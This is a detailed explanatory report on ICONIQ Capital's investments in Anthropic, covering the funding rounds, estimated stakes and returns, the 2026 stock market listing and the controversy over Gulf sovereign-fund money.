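# ICONIQ Capital as an investor in Anthropic

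## What ICONIQ is and how it invests in AI

ICONIQ Capital is an investment firm in San Francisco that manages money for technology founders and other very rich families. Its ICONIQ Growth arm also runs funds that buy stakes in private companies, including Anthropic. ICONIQ led Anthropic's Series F funding round in September 2025 and co-led the next two rounds in 2026.

Dario and Daniela Amodei and five former colleagues from OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021. The company sells its AI models, called Claude, largely to businesses and software developers. It went public in November 2026.

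### How a funding round works

A private company that spends more than it earns usually covers the gap by selling new shares. It sells them in rounds named by letter, from Series A early on to later rounds such as Series F. In each round, one investor, called the lead, proposes a price and negotiates the terms before the others join. Several firms can also co-lead a round. A growth investor is a fund that buys shares once the company has substantial revenue.

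Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $13 billion in its Series F at a post-money valuation of $183 billion. ICONIQ led the round, with Fidelity and Lightspeed as co-leads. A post-money valuation includes the new cash, so the investors valued the company at $170 billion before the round. If all the money bought new shares, the buyers together received 13/183 of the company, or about 7.1%. Earlier shareholders kept the same number of shares but owned a smaller percentage of the company, which investors call dilution. Someone who owned 10% before the round would have owned 10% × 170/183, or about 9.3%, afterwards. If the price was fair, that person's stake kept its value because the company had $13 billion more in cash, but their share of the votes fell if the new shares carried voting rights.

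Investors in private rounds usually buy preferred stock, which carries contractual rights that the common stock held by employees and founders lacks. Typically, preferred shareholders get their money back first if the company is sold or closes, and they can convert to common stock when that pays more. A headline valuation multiplies the price of the newest preferred share by the number of all shares, as if they all had the same rights. It therefore reflects one negotiation, not a price at which anyone could have bought the whole company.

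### From wealth advice to a venture fund

Divesh Makan, Michael Anders and Chad Boeding founded ICONIQ in December 2011. They had been wealth advisers at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and Makan had built his practice around Facebook's early employees. Their timing was good because Facebook went public in May 2012, leaving its early shareholders with a great deal of money to manage. Boeding left in 2018 to start his own advisory firm.

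The investing arm grew out of deals that ICONIQ was already doing for these clients one at a time. Dave Goldberg, then chief executive of SurveyMonkey and a client and close friend of Makan, pressed him to set up a proper fund, according to *Inside Iconiq Growth, one of Silicon Valley’s most mysterious venture capital funds* (Mathews, 2024). Goldberg also helped to recruit Will Griffith, who had spent nine years at the venture firm TCV. Griffith launched ICONIQ Growth in 2013 with a first fund of $509 million. Its seventh fund, which closed in 2024, held $5.75 billion. By then the arm had raised $21 billion in total and backed more than 140 companies, of which 27 had gone public.

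Anthropic was a departure from how Griffith's team usually invests. About half the time, ICONIQ Growth first invests at Series B, when a company has roughly $10 million in annual revenue, and then buys more in later rounds. Mathews reported that it invested $55 million in the data company Snowflake in 2017 and $361 million in total, and that it owned nearly 14% when Snowflake listed in 2020. *Partnering with Anthropic*, ICONIQ's post announcing the Series F, dates the firm's first meeting with Anthropic to early 2023. ICONIQ invested two and a half years later, at a valuation too high for $361 million to buy a 14% stake.

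The funds' returns are only partly public. ICONIQ declined to give Mathews any figures, but an anonymous source said that the first four funds had returned 2.7, 5.5, 5.4 and 1.9 times the money invested, with the fourth still in progress. RIT Capital Partners, an investor, reports in *ICONIQ Capital* a net return of 34% a year to June 2024 on its commitments to six ICONIQ funds since 2015.

ICONIQ as a whole is much larger than its venture funds. Altss' *ICONIQ Capital*, a profile by a data provider, puts the firm's assets under management at $117.5 billion, citing its 2026 Form ADV, a disclosure that investment advisers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. ICONIQ has discretion over about $85.8 billion of that, meaning it can buy and sell without asking the client each time. The commonly quoted figure of $100 billion may also be correct, because ICONIQ counts net asset value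 plus money that investors have promised but not yet paid in, whereas the regulatory measure does not subtract debts.

### Clients, limited partners and conflicts of interest

ICONIQ describes three investing divisions: investment management for families and institutions, venture and growth investing, and real assets such as buildings and data infrastructure. A fourth division, ICONIQ Impact, organizes philanthropy. The investment management division is why people call ICONIQ a family office, which is a firm that manages a rich family's investments, taxes, property and giving. In 2024, by Mathews' account, this division managed about $60 billion for fewer than 300 families, and the typical family had more than $250 million with the firm.

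It is unusual for a wealth manager to run its own venture funds, and doing so creates a conflict of interest. ICONIQ Capital's *Client Relationship Summary* (2024), a document that US rules require, explains that clients whose money goes into an ICONIQ fund may pay both for the advice and to the fund, which gives the firm an incentive to put their money there. The firm also has an incentive to steer the best opportunities to the clients who pay the highest fees. In some relationships, ICONIQ advises only on funds that it manages itself. It has a legal duty to act in its clients' best interest, and the summary reports no disciplinary history. These disclosures are standard and are not evidence of wrongdoing, but they matter for a deal like Anthropic's, where many people wanted shares and ICONIQ had to decide who got them.

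ICONIQ does not publish a client list. Its best-documented clients are the Facebook co-founders Mark Zuckerberg and Dustin Moskovitz, whose wealth Makan managed, and Sheryl Sandberg, whom he worked with before she joined Facebook. Mathews also lists people other newspapers have reported as clients, including Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella. Published lists have also included Mike Krieger, an Instagram co-founder who now helps run Anthropic's Labs team.

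None of this shows that any of these people owned a piece of Anthropic through ICONIQ. The firm advises its clients mostly on other managers' funds. The money in ICONIQ Growth's own funds comes from limited partners, who do not choose the investments. The two groups overlap less than they once did. About two-thirds of the limited partners in the 2013 fund came from the wealth management side, but clients supplied less than 20% of the capital in the seventh fund. The rest came from outsiders such as RIT, a British investment trust, and founders whose companies ICONIQ had backed, such as Olivier Pomel of the software company Datadog. A limited partner has an interest in Anthropic through a fund only if that fund bought shares. A person could also hold a stake outside the funds, since ICONIQ manages some clients' direct investments and has offered limited partners the chance to invest alongside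 its funds.

Zuckerberg's position raises a different problem because he runs Meta, which develops AI models that compete with Claude, and in 2024 he sat on ICONIQ's ten-member advisory council. A lead investor normally sees a company's confidential accounts and plans before it agrees a price, so Anthropic had reason to care about what ICONIQ's people might pass on. Zuckerberg might also have wondered why his wealth manager was financing a rival. There is no public evidence that any information leaked or that anyone complained. ICONIQ states that its venture work is separate from the advisory services of its other divisions. That statement covers the wealth managers who handle a client's portfolio, but not what advisory council members hear about individual holdings. The firm's rules on that are not public.

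### What ICONIQ Growth buys in AI

According to its *AI* page, ICONIQ backs foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Claude), infrastructure for AI agents, and applications. It invested in the last two first. Griffith told Mathews in July 2024 that his team had made six new AI investments in the previous year, all around Series B. They included Writer, which sells text-generating AI to companies, and Pinecone, whose database stores information in a form that language models can search. ICONIQ announced that it was joining Pinecone's $100 million Series B alongside Andreessen Horowitz and others. It invested in Glean, an AI company that sells to large businesses, in the same period.

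ICONIQ's AI investments then grew larger. It first backed ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, in 2024. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised ElevenLabs, reported that ICONIQ Growth and Andreessen Horowitz co-led the company's $180 million Series C in January 2025. ElevenLabs raised a $500 million Series D at an $11 billion valuation in February 2026. ICONIQ wrote in *Tripling Down on ElevenLabs* that it took part in that round, but Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, names Sequoia Capital as the lead. ICONIQ also led a $120 million Series C for the analytics company Omni at a $1.5 billion valuation, and it holds stakes in Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, and Legora, which makes software for lawyers. Matt Jacobson, a partner at ICONIQ, told Axios that the hard part of valuing such companies was looking past their revenue growth to the product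 itself. He felt "exceptionally strongly" about Anthropic in that respect and less strongly about some other companies.

The record for 2026 is less complete. ICONIQ's *Portfolio Updates* page announces support for Conduct, whose software helps large companies understand and change their customized systems, and for the design company Paper. F4 Fund's *ICONIQ Growth*, a profile on a site for founders seeking investors, says that ICONIQ co-led Conduct's Series A in June and a $100 million Series C for the accounting software company Rillet in August. The profile also lists OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, as a holding, but this needs confirmation because F4 Fund wrongly names ICONIQ as the lead of ElevenLabs' Series D. ICONIQ may have received OpenAI shares without investing in it directly, since OpenAI bought Statsig, an ICONIQ company, in 2025, and buyers often pay in shares. ICONIQ's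 own list does not settle the question because, as ICONIQ's *In Good Company* explains, it omits holdings that are subject to confidentiality.

Several of these companies are also Anthropic's customers. In its Series F post, ICONIQ named Ramp, Legora and Snowflake among the businesses building on Claude. *Tripling Down on Anthropic*, ICONIQ's post announcing the Series H, is labeled "Written by Claude, edited by humans" and gives figures for three portfolio companies. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, put more than a million lines of AI-suggested code into use in 30 days. The payments company Stripe gave Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to 1,370 engineers and converted 10,000 lines from one programming language to another in four days, a job it had estimated at ten engineering weeks. At Notion, which makes a workplace app, teams start more than 30 agent tasks at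 once from a single board. ICONIQ also uses Claude Code itself, according to its Series G post, *Deepening our Partnership with Anthropic*.

Unlike an outside analyst, ICONIQ could ask companies it part-owned whether the product worked. It also helped Anthropic find customers. ICONIQ says it introduced Anthropic to Fortune 500 executives, many of whom went on to make Claude central to their AI plans. These sales added to the revenue on which investors based Anthropic's next valuation, but probably not by much, since that revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026. Three success stories picked by a shareholder are weak evidence about Claude, and reports from a wider group of companies are a better test.

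### The State of AI surveys

ICONIQ surveys executives about AI roughly twice a year. The *2025 State of AI Report* (2025) surveyed 300 executives at software companies in April 2025. The *2026 State of AI* (2026), published in January, surveyed about 300 executives building AI products. The *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), published in July, surveyed about 305 in the second quarter of 2026. The first two reports note that respondents included some of ICONIQ's portfolio companies.

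The executives have become steadily more optimistic about returns. In the July edition, they expected AI products to bring in 42% of their revenue in 2026, up from 32% in 2025, and 53% in 2027. They expected gross margin on those products, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing them, to rise from 45% to 53% and then 59%. SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy* (2026), a summary for software founders, points out some weaknesses in the revenue figures: the later numbers are the companies' own projections, the average leaves out firms that earn nearly everything from AI, and a $10 million company counts as much as a $2 billion one.

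Costs are harder to control. Companies expected to spend 16% of revenue on AI for their own staff in 2026, up from 11%, and 92% found the true cost hard to predict. One builder had budgeted ten cents for each run of an automated workflow, but the cost passed $1.50 as the agents retried and corrected themselves. Coding help brought the largest productivity gains, 48% at fast-growing companies and 32% elsewhere. Agents in general were disappointing, with average gains below 30% for companies of every size.

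The most relevant result for Anthropic is that 81% of companies in the July edition used its models, up from 51% six months earlier. OpenAI's share was 71% and Google's was 50%. ICONIQ published these figures about two months after it co-led Anthropic's Series H, so readers have good reason to question how far to trust them.

The thirty-point jump in Anthropic's share is too large to be chance, since luck alone would rarely produce a gap of more than seven points between two random samples of about 300. ICONIQ's own portfolio companies probably don't account for it either. If Anthropic's share had stayed at 51% among the other respondents and every portfolio company in the sample used Claude, portfolio companies would have to make up about 61% of the sample, or about 187 of 305 respondents. That is more than the entire portfolio as ICONIQ counted it in 2024, though the bound is loose because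 the portfolio has grown since and several executives might answer for one company. A broader bias toward Anthropic is harder to rule out, because if the survey mainly reaches people ICONIQ knows, ICONIQ may have recommended Anthropic to them.

Two outside checks suggest that at least the direction is right. When the January edition came out, Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data* highlighted the finding that startups were using Google more than Anthropic. ICONIQ published that result even though it was already a large Anthropic shareholder. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, according to F4 Fund, but its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* also reported that Anthropic's share had grown more since May 2025 than any other leading lab's, with 44% of surveyed enterprises using Anthropic in production. That survey came before ICONIQ's July edition and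 covered a different population, so it cannot confirm the 81% figure.

ICONIQ's count of users doesn't measure how much each company uses a supplier. A company that runs its whole product on Claude counts the same as one that sends it an occasional query, and the average respondent in ICONIQ's July survey used 3.3 suppliers, up from 2.8 in 2025. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, OpenAI still took about 56% of spending.

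ICONIQ's most trustworthy findings are probably those that went against its interests as an Anthropic shareholder. In January it wrote that base models were becoming more interchangeable, that companies ranked cost second only to reliability when choosing one, and that many sent most of their work to smaller models and kept the expensive ones for hard cases. By July the share of companies renting models from the leading labs had fallen from 85% to 80%, while use of open-source models had risen slightly to 40%. If this continues, suppliers will find it harder to maintain their prices. ICONIQ co-led two more Anthropic funding rounds after publishing the January findings. It may have judged that Claude was an exception, or that a growing market would outweigh thinner margins. It had also invested in many application companies that would gain from cheaper models, so it stood to do reasonably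 well whether or not prices fell.

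## What ICONIQ bought in Anthropic, from the Series F to the stock market listing

### The Series F

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was close to raising $5 billion at a valuation of $170 billion, with ICONIQ as lead investor. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion four months earlier. According to a summary of the report on the technology news site OODAloop, the valuation had risen partly because Anthropic's annual recurring revenue had quadrupled since January to about $4 billion and investors were competing for stakes in fast-growing AI companies. When the round closed on September 2, it had grown to $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion.

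As the round more than doubled in size, Anthropic used the extra demand mainly to sell more shares rather than to raise the price. The final valuation, excluding the new money, was $170 billion, the same figure the newspaper had reported in July. The share price did not change if the July figure also excluded new money, and it rose by about 3% if that figure included the planned $5 billion.

Anthropic did not explain the increase when it announced the round. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, spoke of "exponential growth in demand", and the company reported that run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $5 billion in August. It planned to spend the money on capacity for business customers, safety research and international expansion. Bellan, in *Anthropic raises $13B Series F at $183B valuation*, put more weight on the cost of keeping up with rivals such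 as OpenAI. Both explanations are plausible and compatible, since a company that expects to need a lot of cash has good reason to take more when investors offer it at the same price.

### The Series G and Series H

Five months later, Anthropic (2026) announced a $30 billion Series G at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the investment firm Coatue led the round. ICONIQ called itself a co-lead, and Anthropic listed it as one of five, with D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund and the Emirati state fund MGX. ICONIQ's role was smaller than in the Series F, so it probably had less say over the terms.

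In May 2026 Anthropic raised another $65 billion in its Series H, at a valuation of $965 billion. ICONIQ again described itself as a co-lead. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* names four other firms as the leads: Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia. The two accounts are consistent if Anthropic ranked co-leads below leads, as it had in February. Anthropic needed much of the money for computing. It described new agreements, in the copy of the announcement published by GIC, for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, as well as access to SpaceX's data centers.

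The valuation rose more than fivefold between the Series F and the Series H, but revenue rose faster. In September 2025 investors paid up to 37 times run-rate revenue ($183 billion against a little over $5 billion). In May 2026 they paid about 21 times ($965 billion against $47 billion). ICONIQ's gain over those months came from Anthropic's growth, since investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue. A growing company's run-rate revenue is higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO*, Bercea's guide to the listing, which is based on the company's filings.

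### How ICONIQ explained its investments

ICONIQ published a post about each of the three rounds. In the first post, it argued that large companies wanted AI they could trust, and that Anthropic combined strong models with safety and reliability. It pointed to Anthropic's 300,000 business customers, its popularity with software developers, and its use of several companies' clouds and chips to run its models. ICONIQ also relied on personal acquaintance since early 2023, and praised Dario Amodei for understanding both the potential of AI and its risks.

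By February 2026, ICONIQ's case for Anthropic centered on Claude Code. ICONIQ wrote that the product had reached $2.5 billion in run-rate revenue less than nine months after its launch. It also thought Claude Code could help Anthropic improve its products faster, since Anthropic's engineers were using it for nearly all of them. ICONIQ expected Cowork, an assistant for office work, to do for other employees what Claude Code had done for programmers.

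In the third post, ICONIQ wrote that it had first invested because it believed Anthropic was building the best models, and that Anthropic had since built "something far bigger" on top of them. ICONIQ now described Claude as a platform that businesses would build on for years, with separate products for healthcare, finance, design and security.

Safety became less prominent over the three posts. The word appears several times in the first and not at all in the other two. The second still says a good deal about responsible and trustworthy AI, but the third mentions responsibility only once, near the end. This may only reflect that Anthropic had many more products and customers to write about by May 2026. The posts are also marketing aimed at founders and executives, and none discusses whether the price was reasonable. They are weak evidence of why ICONIQ invested, though they give a better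 idea of what it thought would impress other founders.

### How much ICONIQ invested

ICONIQ has not published the size of its stake. The most detailed figures come from *造富盛宴临近兑现*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 that cites unnamed people familiar with the investments. According to them, ICONIQ had put more than $6 billion into Anthropic, its largest deal ever, and the stake was worth about $17 billion at the Series H valuation. ICONIQ and Anthropic declined to comment.

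On those figures, ICONIQ owned about 1.8% of Anthropic (17/965) and had made at most 2.8 times its money. That multiple is lower than the return on the Series F alone. The announced valuations put a ceiling on that return. A Series F share gained from the rise between $183 billion and the $350 billion at which investors valued Anthropic just before the Series G, and then from the rise between $380 billion and the $900 billion just before the Series H:

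(350 / 183) × (900 / 380) ≈ 4.5

This is a ceiling because it counts only the dilution from the two later rounds, and Anthropic was also issuing shares to employees and others. The share prices give the exact figure. Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*, a page from a marketplace for private shares, lists a main price of $140.97 in the Series F, $259.14 in the Series G and $589.01 in the Series H. By the Series H, a dollar invested in the Series F had become $4.18, and one invested in the Series G had become $2.27.

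ICONIQ's lower overall return means that it invested much of its money in later rounds. Suppose it invested exactly $6 billion, its stake was worth exactly $17 billion, and it bought all its shares in these three rounds at the main price. If it had skipped the Series H, it would have invested about $1.8 billion in the Series F and $4.2 billion in the Series G. If it had skipped the Series G, it would have invested about $3.5 billion in the Series F and $2.5 billion in the Series H. Because it took part in all three, its Series F investment should be between $1.8 billion and $3.5 billion. This range is sensitive to the inputs, and a total investment of $6.5 billion would lower it to between $1.2 billion and $3.3 billion.

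A separate report also suggests this. The newsletter Ben's Bites summarized a Bloomberg profile by Natasha Mascarenhas, whose sources said that ICONIQ invested $3 billion in AI startups in 2025. Of the three rounds, only the Series F took place that year. If the $3 billion covers all of ICONIQ's AI investments in 2025, at least half of the $6 billion went into Anthropic in 2026, at roughly two to four times the Series F price.

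It is also unclear whose money this was. ICONIQ Growth's $5.75 billion seventh fund could not have paid for the whole stake, even if it had bought nothing else. ICONIQ may have used several funds, a newer fund, or money that clients and limited partners invested alongside its funds.

In 2025, ICONIQ paid more than 12 times the $11.23 a share that Anthropic had charged in May 2023, a few months after the two first met. No public record shows whether ICONIQ tried to buy shares in 2023, or could have. Menlo Ventures did invest that year, when Anthropic had almost no revenue, and its partner Venky Ganesan later recalled that hardly anyone else wanted to. The unnamed sources put Menlo's total investment at just over $1 billion and its stake at less than 2%. ICONIQ got a similar stake for about six times the money, but it took much less risk of losing everything, because Anthropic had $5 billion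 in run-rate revenue by the time ICONIQ invested.

### The stock market listing

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. It had split its stock ten for one on September 17, as reported in 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), a Chinese news flash. The Series H price of $589.01 was equivalent to $58.90 after the split, so investors in that round had made 41% in six months.

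| Round | Post-money valuation | Main share price, adjusted for the split | ICONIQ's role | Value of $1 invested, at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | $183 billion | $14.10 | Lead | $5.89 |
| Series G, February 2026 | $380 billion | $25.91 | One of five co-leads | $3.20 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $965 billion | $58.90 | Co-lead, by its own account | $1.41 |

If ICONIQ's stake was worth $17 billion at the Series H price, it contained about 289 million new shares. At $83 each, they were worth about $24 billion, or four times an investment of $6 billion. Some people had expected Anthropic to list at up to $2 trillion, which could double the value of ICONIQ's stake, according to the October article. At the actual listing price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion including stock options and other shares it had promised to issue, or $1.1 trillion counting only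 existing shares.

The $24 billion estimate could be well off. The October article also valued Menlo's stake at $14 billion at the Series H price, which would be about $20 billion at $83 a share. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) cites CNBC's figure of about $25 billion for the same stake. If the ICONIQ estimate is off by the same proportion in either direction, its holding would be worth between $19 billion and $30 billion.

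Anthropic's listing was the largest stock market debut on record. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering raised $93.5 billion, and that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. The shares first traded at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). By November 24, three trading days later, they had fallen to $81.91, just below the offering price, and ICONIQ's estimated holding had fallen from $32 billion at the first trade to under $24 billion.

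ICONIQ did not sell any shares in the offering. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had reported an earlier plan to let existing shareholders sell, but only the seven co-founders did. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each of them sold 3,378,378 shares. That makes 23,648,646 shares in all, which matches the total Anthropic gave for all selling shareholders.

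ICONIQ almost certainly still held its whole stake in early December because of the lock-up, an agreement that stops existing shareholders from selling for a period after a listing. Bercea reports that nearly all of Anthropic's earlier shareholders agreed to one. For most, it lasts up to 180 days, until May 17, 2027. For the co-founders and certain investors with more than 0.5% of the company, it lasts up to 365 days, until November 18, 2027. ICONIQ is probably in the second group because its estimated stake is about three times that threshold, but it could fall outside the group if it split the shares among several funds.

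Both lock-ups end in stages. On the first day of trading, only employees, former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell. The next release, of up to 303 million shares, is due on December 15, 2026, and three more follow by February 2. How many of those shares belong to ICONIQ is not public. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) calculates that about 1.6 billion shares will have become available by February 2, more than Anthropic sold in the offering, and argues that this supply could push the price down. ICONIQ's holding is about a quarter the size of the offering, so the firm would probably have to sell gradually. It could also pass the shares on to its limited partners and let them decide when to sell, as venture funds often do. Until ICONIQ sells or distributes the shares, the gain is unrealized, and the limited partners'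 part of it will be smaller once ICONIQ has taken its fees and its share of the profit.

### Which terms are public

The main rights attached to ICONIQ's shares are public because a Delaware company has to set them out in its charter, which it files with the state. Forge Global takes its figures from these filings. It shows the same basic terms for each of the three rounds:

- **Liquidation preference:** In a sale or closure, preferred shareholders could either take back exactly what they had paid or convert to common stock, but not both.
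- **Dividend:** The rate was 6% a year and non-cumulative, so if Anthropic skipped a year, it did not owe the money later.
- **Conversion:** Each preferred share converted into one common share.
- **Ranking:** All the rounds ranked equally, so later investors could not collect before earlier ones.

These are ordinary terms for a venture investment, and they gave ICONIQ little that other investors in the same rounds lacked. The preference would have mattered only if Anthropic's value had collapsed. Anthropic had raised about $118 billion in total by the Series H, or about 12% of its valuation in that round, so, leaving debts aside, a sale for more than that amount would have returned every preferred shareholder's money. The preference ended with the listing, after which all of Anthropic's roughly 13.4 billion outstanding shares with economic rights were common stock.

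According to Forge Global's figures, the $65 billion Series H included about $5.5 billion of shares at $50.48 or $20.93, far below the main price of $589.01 (all prices are before the split). These were probably older loans and similar agreements converting into stock at prices Anthropic had fixed years before. The $20.93 price also appears in the Series E, F and G, which supports this explanation. Nothing suggests that ICONIQ received the cheaper shares. If it did, the estimates of how it divided its money between the rounds would be wrong.

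ICONIQ has not disclosed how much it invested in each round, which of its funds or clients hold the shares, or what it charges them. It is also not known whether ICONIQ has a side letter, a separate agreement that gives one investor extra rights. Such letters often cover access to financial information or the right to buy shares in later rounds. A right to buy shares could explain why ICONIQ invested in three consecutive rounds, but Anthropic may simply have wanted it back.

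Anthropic did not have to answer these questions in its prospectus. US rules require a company to name the holders of more than 5% of any class of its voting shares. Even if all of ICONIQ's estimated 289 million shares were Class A stock, which carries one vote a share, they would be about 3.7% of that class. But large investment managers in the US must report their holdings of listed shares every quarter, and the reports for the end of 2026 are due in mid-February 2027. ICONIQ's report should show how many Class A shares it controls, though not what it paid for them.

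## The dispute over Gulf state money in the round ICONIQ led

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), joined ICONIQ in the Series F. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had "previously ignored". Six weeks before the round closed, Dario Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would start looking for money in the Middle East and explained why he disliked the idea.

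### Anthropic's earlier stance

The crypto exchange FTX bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million in 2021. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold the shares to repay customers. In March 2024 CNBC reported, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. According to The Block, one of those sources said Anthropic's executives had cited national security. PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* repeats this account but also relies on CNBC, so the claim rests on a single report.

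Anthropic's objection did not cover every Gulf state. Court filings from the same day show that the largest buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. It agreed to buy 16.7 million shares, according to CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024). The money went to FTX's estate, not to Anthropic, but a Gulf state became a shareholder more than a year before ICONIQ did.

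By 2025, Anthropic was willing to seek Gulf money for itself. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* later called this "a major reversal" of the company's earlier refusal of Saudi money. That is only partly right, because the 2025 plan concerned the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic has since sold shares directly to the Saudi state.

### Amodei's memo

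Amodei posted the memo on Slack on July 20, 2025, and WIRED obtained it. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes him as saying that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in capital and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder" to stay at the frontier.

According to WIRED, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for keeping large AI data centers out of the Middle East, because without a rule covering every company, each would gain by getting closer to the region's governments than its rivals did. Anthropic lost that argument, and other companies were now willing to train their largest models there. Amodei wanted Gulf investment to offset part of the resulting disadvantage. The American Bazaar quoted him as writing, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are."

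Amodei conceded that the plan would enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside". But he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He also acknowledged that Gulf investors would gain some soft power over Anthropic, because the company would have a reason to keep them happy if it hoped for more money in the next round. He expected critics to call Anthropic hypocritical, which he treated mainly as a public relations problem.

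Anthropic's chief executive planned to address the soft power problem by limiting what the company would accept. It would look for "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", see how much it could raise that way, and refuse if an investor asked for anything more. These were intentions he had described to his staff, and Anthropic could have dropped them without telling anyone.

### Did Anthropic need the money?

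The case for accepting Gulf money is strongest if Anthropic could not keep up without it and refusing it would have achieved little. Anthropic's founders believe a safety-focused company has to build leading models to influence how the industry develops. If it falls behind for lack of money, less careful companies set the standard, and Gulf states still own shares in those companies.

The second claim has held up well, because a refusal by Anthropic would not have kept Abu Dhabi out of frontier AI. MGX, an investment firm that Abu Dhabi set up with Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners, has invested in two of Anthropic's main competitors. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round and joined a $20 billion round at xAI. MGX's first fund closed with $49 billion.

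The first claim looks weaker now than it did in July 2025. Demand for the Series F was strong enough that other investors could probably have replaced QIA on similar terms. This is uncertain because QIA's money may have been part of that demand and the amount is not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026 and had spent very little of what it had raised. He also put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it could still use far more money than it had.

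Amodei could not have known in July 2025 that Anthropic's revenue would grow more than tenfold in a year. His decision was a reasonable hedge against running short of money. With hindsight, Anthropic would probably have stayed at the frontier without any Gulf investor.

### The critics' case

The fullest criticism is The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026), published shortly after the Series H. It contrasts MGX's investments with a policy paper from May in which Anthropic argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. Amodei had made the same argument in a 2024 essay. The Intercept points out that the UAE has no political parties, free press or open elections, and that the advocacy group Freedom House scores it 18 out of 100 for freedom.

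The article also reports that MGX's chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, oversees national security and intelligence and chairs G42. In 2020 Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, linked Tahnoun and G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that *The New York Times* had reported was a tool for government surveillance. This makes investment from the UAE harder to defend than investment from a state that merely lacks elections, because the person in charge of the investment has also been linked to the kind of surveillance that Amodei warns about. Platformer quotes Amodei's argument that today's autocracies depend on people who sometimes refuse to carry out orders, whereas "AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits".

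Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi's stake suggests Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism are "a cynical policy position" more than a sincere belief. He thinks the company talks about national security partly to avoid regulation, though he broadly supports its calls to restrict chip exports.

Amodei had already answered the charge of inconsistency in the memo. He saw no contradiction in asking for a rule that binds everyone and, if the rule fails, declining to follow it alone. A company can support a carbon tax without volunteering to pay one while its competitors pay nothing. This answers the charge of hypocrisy only if Anthropic keeps arguing for the rule, and it doesn't address the harm a richer Emirati government might do to people.

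The memo is some evidence against Tokson's reading. Amodei was writing privately to employees, and he treated the enrichment of dictators as a real downside, which a cynic would have had less reason to mention. But Tokson is right that Anthropic's stated principles did not stop it when the money was large enough, so its critics can fairly discount those principles a little.

Amodei also defended taking the money by distinguishing shareholders from governments that host data centers. A government with a data center on its territory can cut the power, seize the chips, or try to copy the model running on them. A fund with a small stake can only sell its shares, decline to invest again, or vote if its shares carry votes. The distinction is sound, but it addresses the worry about direct control much better than the worry about soft power, which comes from the prospect of further investment rather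 than the shares a fund already owns.

### Which Gulf funds invested

Anthropic sold shares to Gulf state funds in each of the three rounds after the memo, and again in its stock market listing.

| Sale | Gulf state investor | Role |
|---|---|---|
| FTX's shares, March 2024 | Mubadala | Largest buyer |
| Series F, September 2025 | QIA | Significant investor |
| Series G, February 2026 | MGX | One of five co-leads |
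| | QIA | Significant investor |
| Series H, May 2026 | MGX | Significant investor |
| | QIA | Investor, by its own account |
| Listing, November 2026 | MGX | Bought more shares, according to Bloomberg |

The roles in the Series F and Series G come from Anthropic's own announcements. Anthropic (2026) listed MGX among the significant investors in the Series H and did not mention QIA, but QIA (2026) announced that it had taken part for the third round in a row. QIA probably invested less than the funds on Anthropic's list. Temasek, another state investor in these announcements, belongs to Singapore, as GIC does. No Gulf fund took part in the private sale alongside the listing, since all the buyers named in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) were technology companies.

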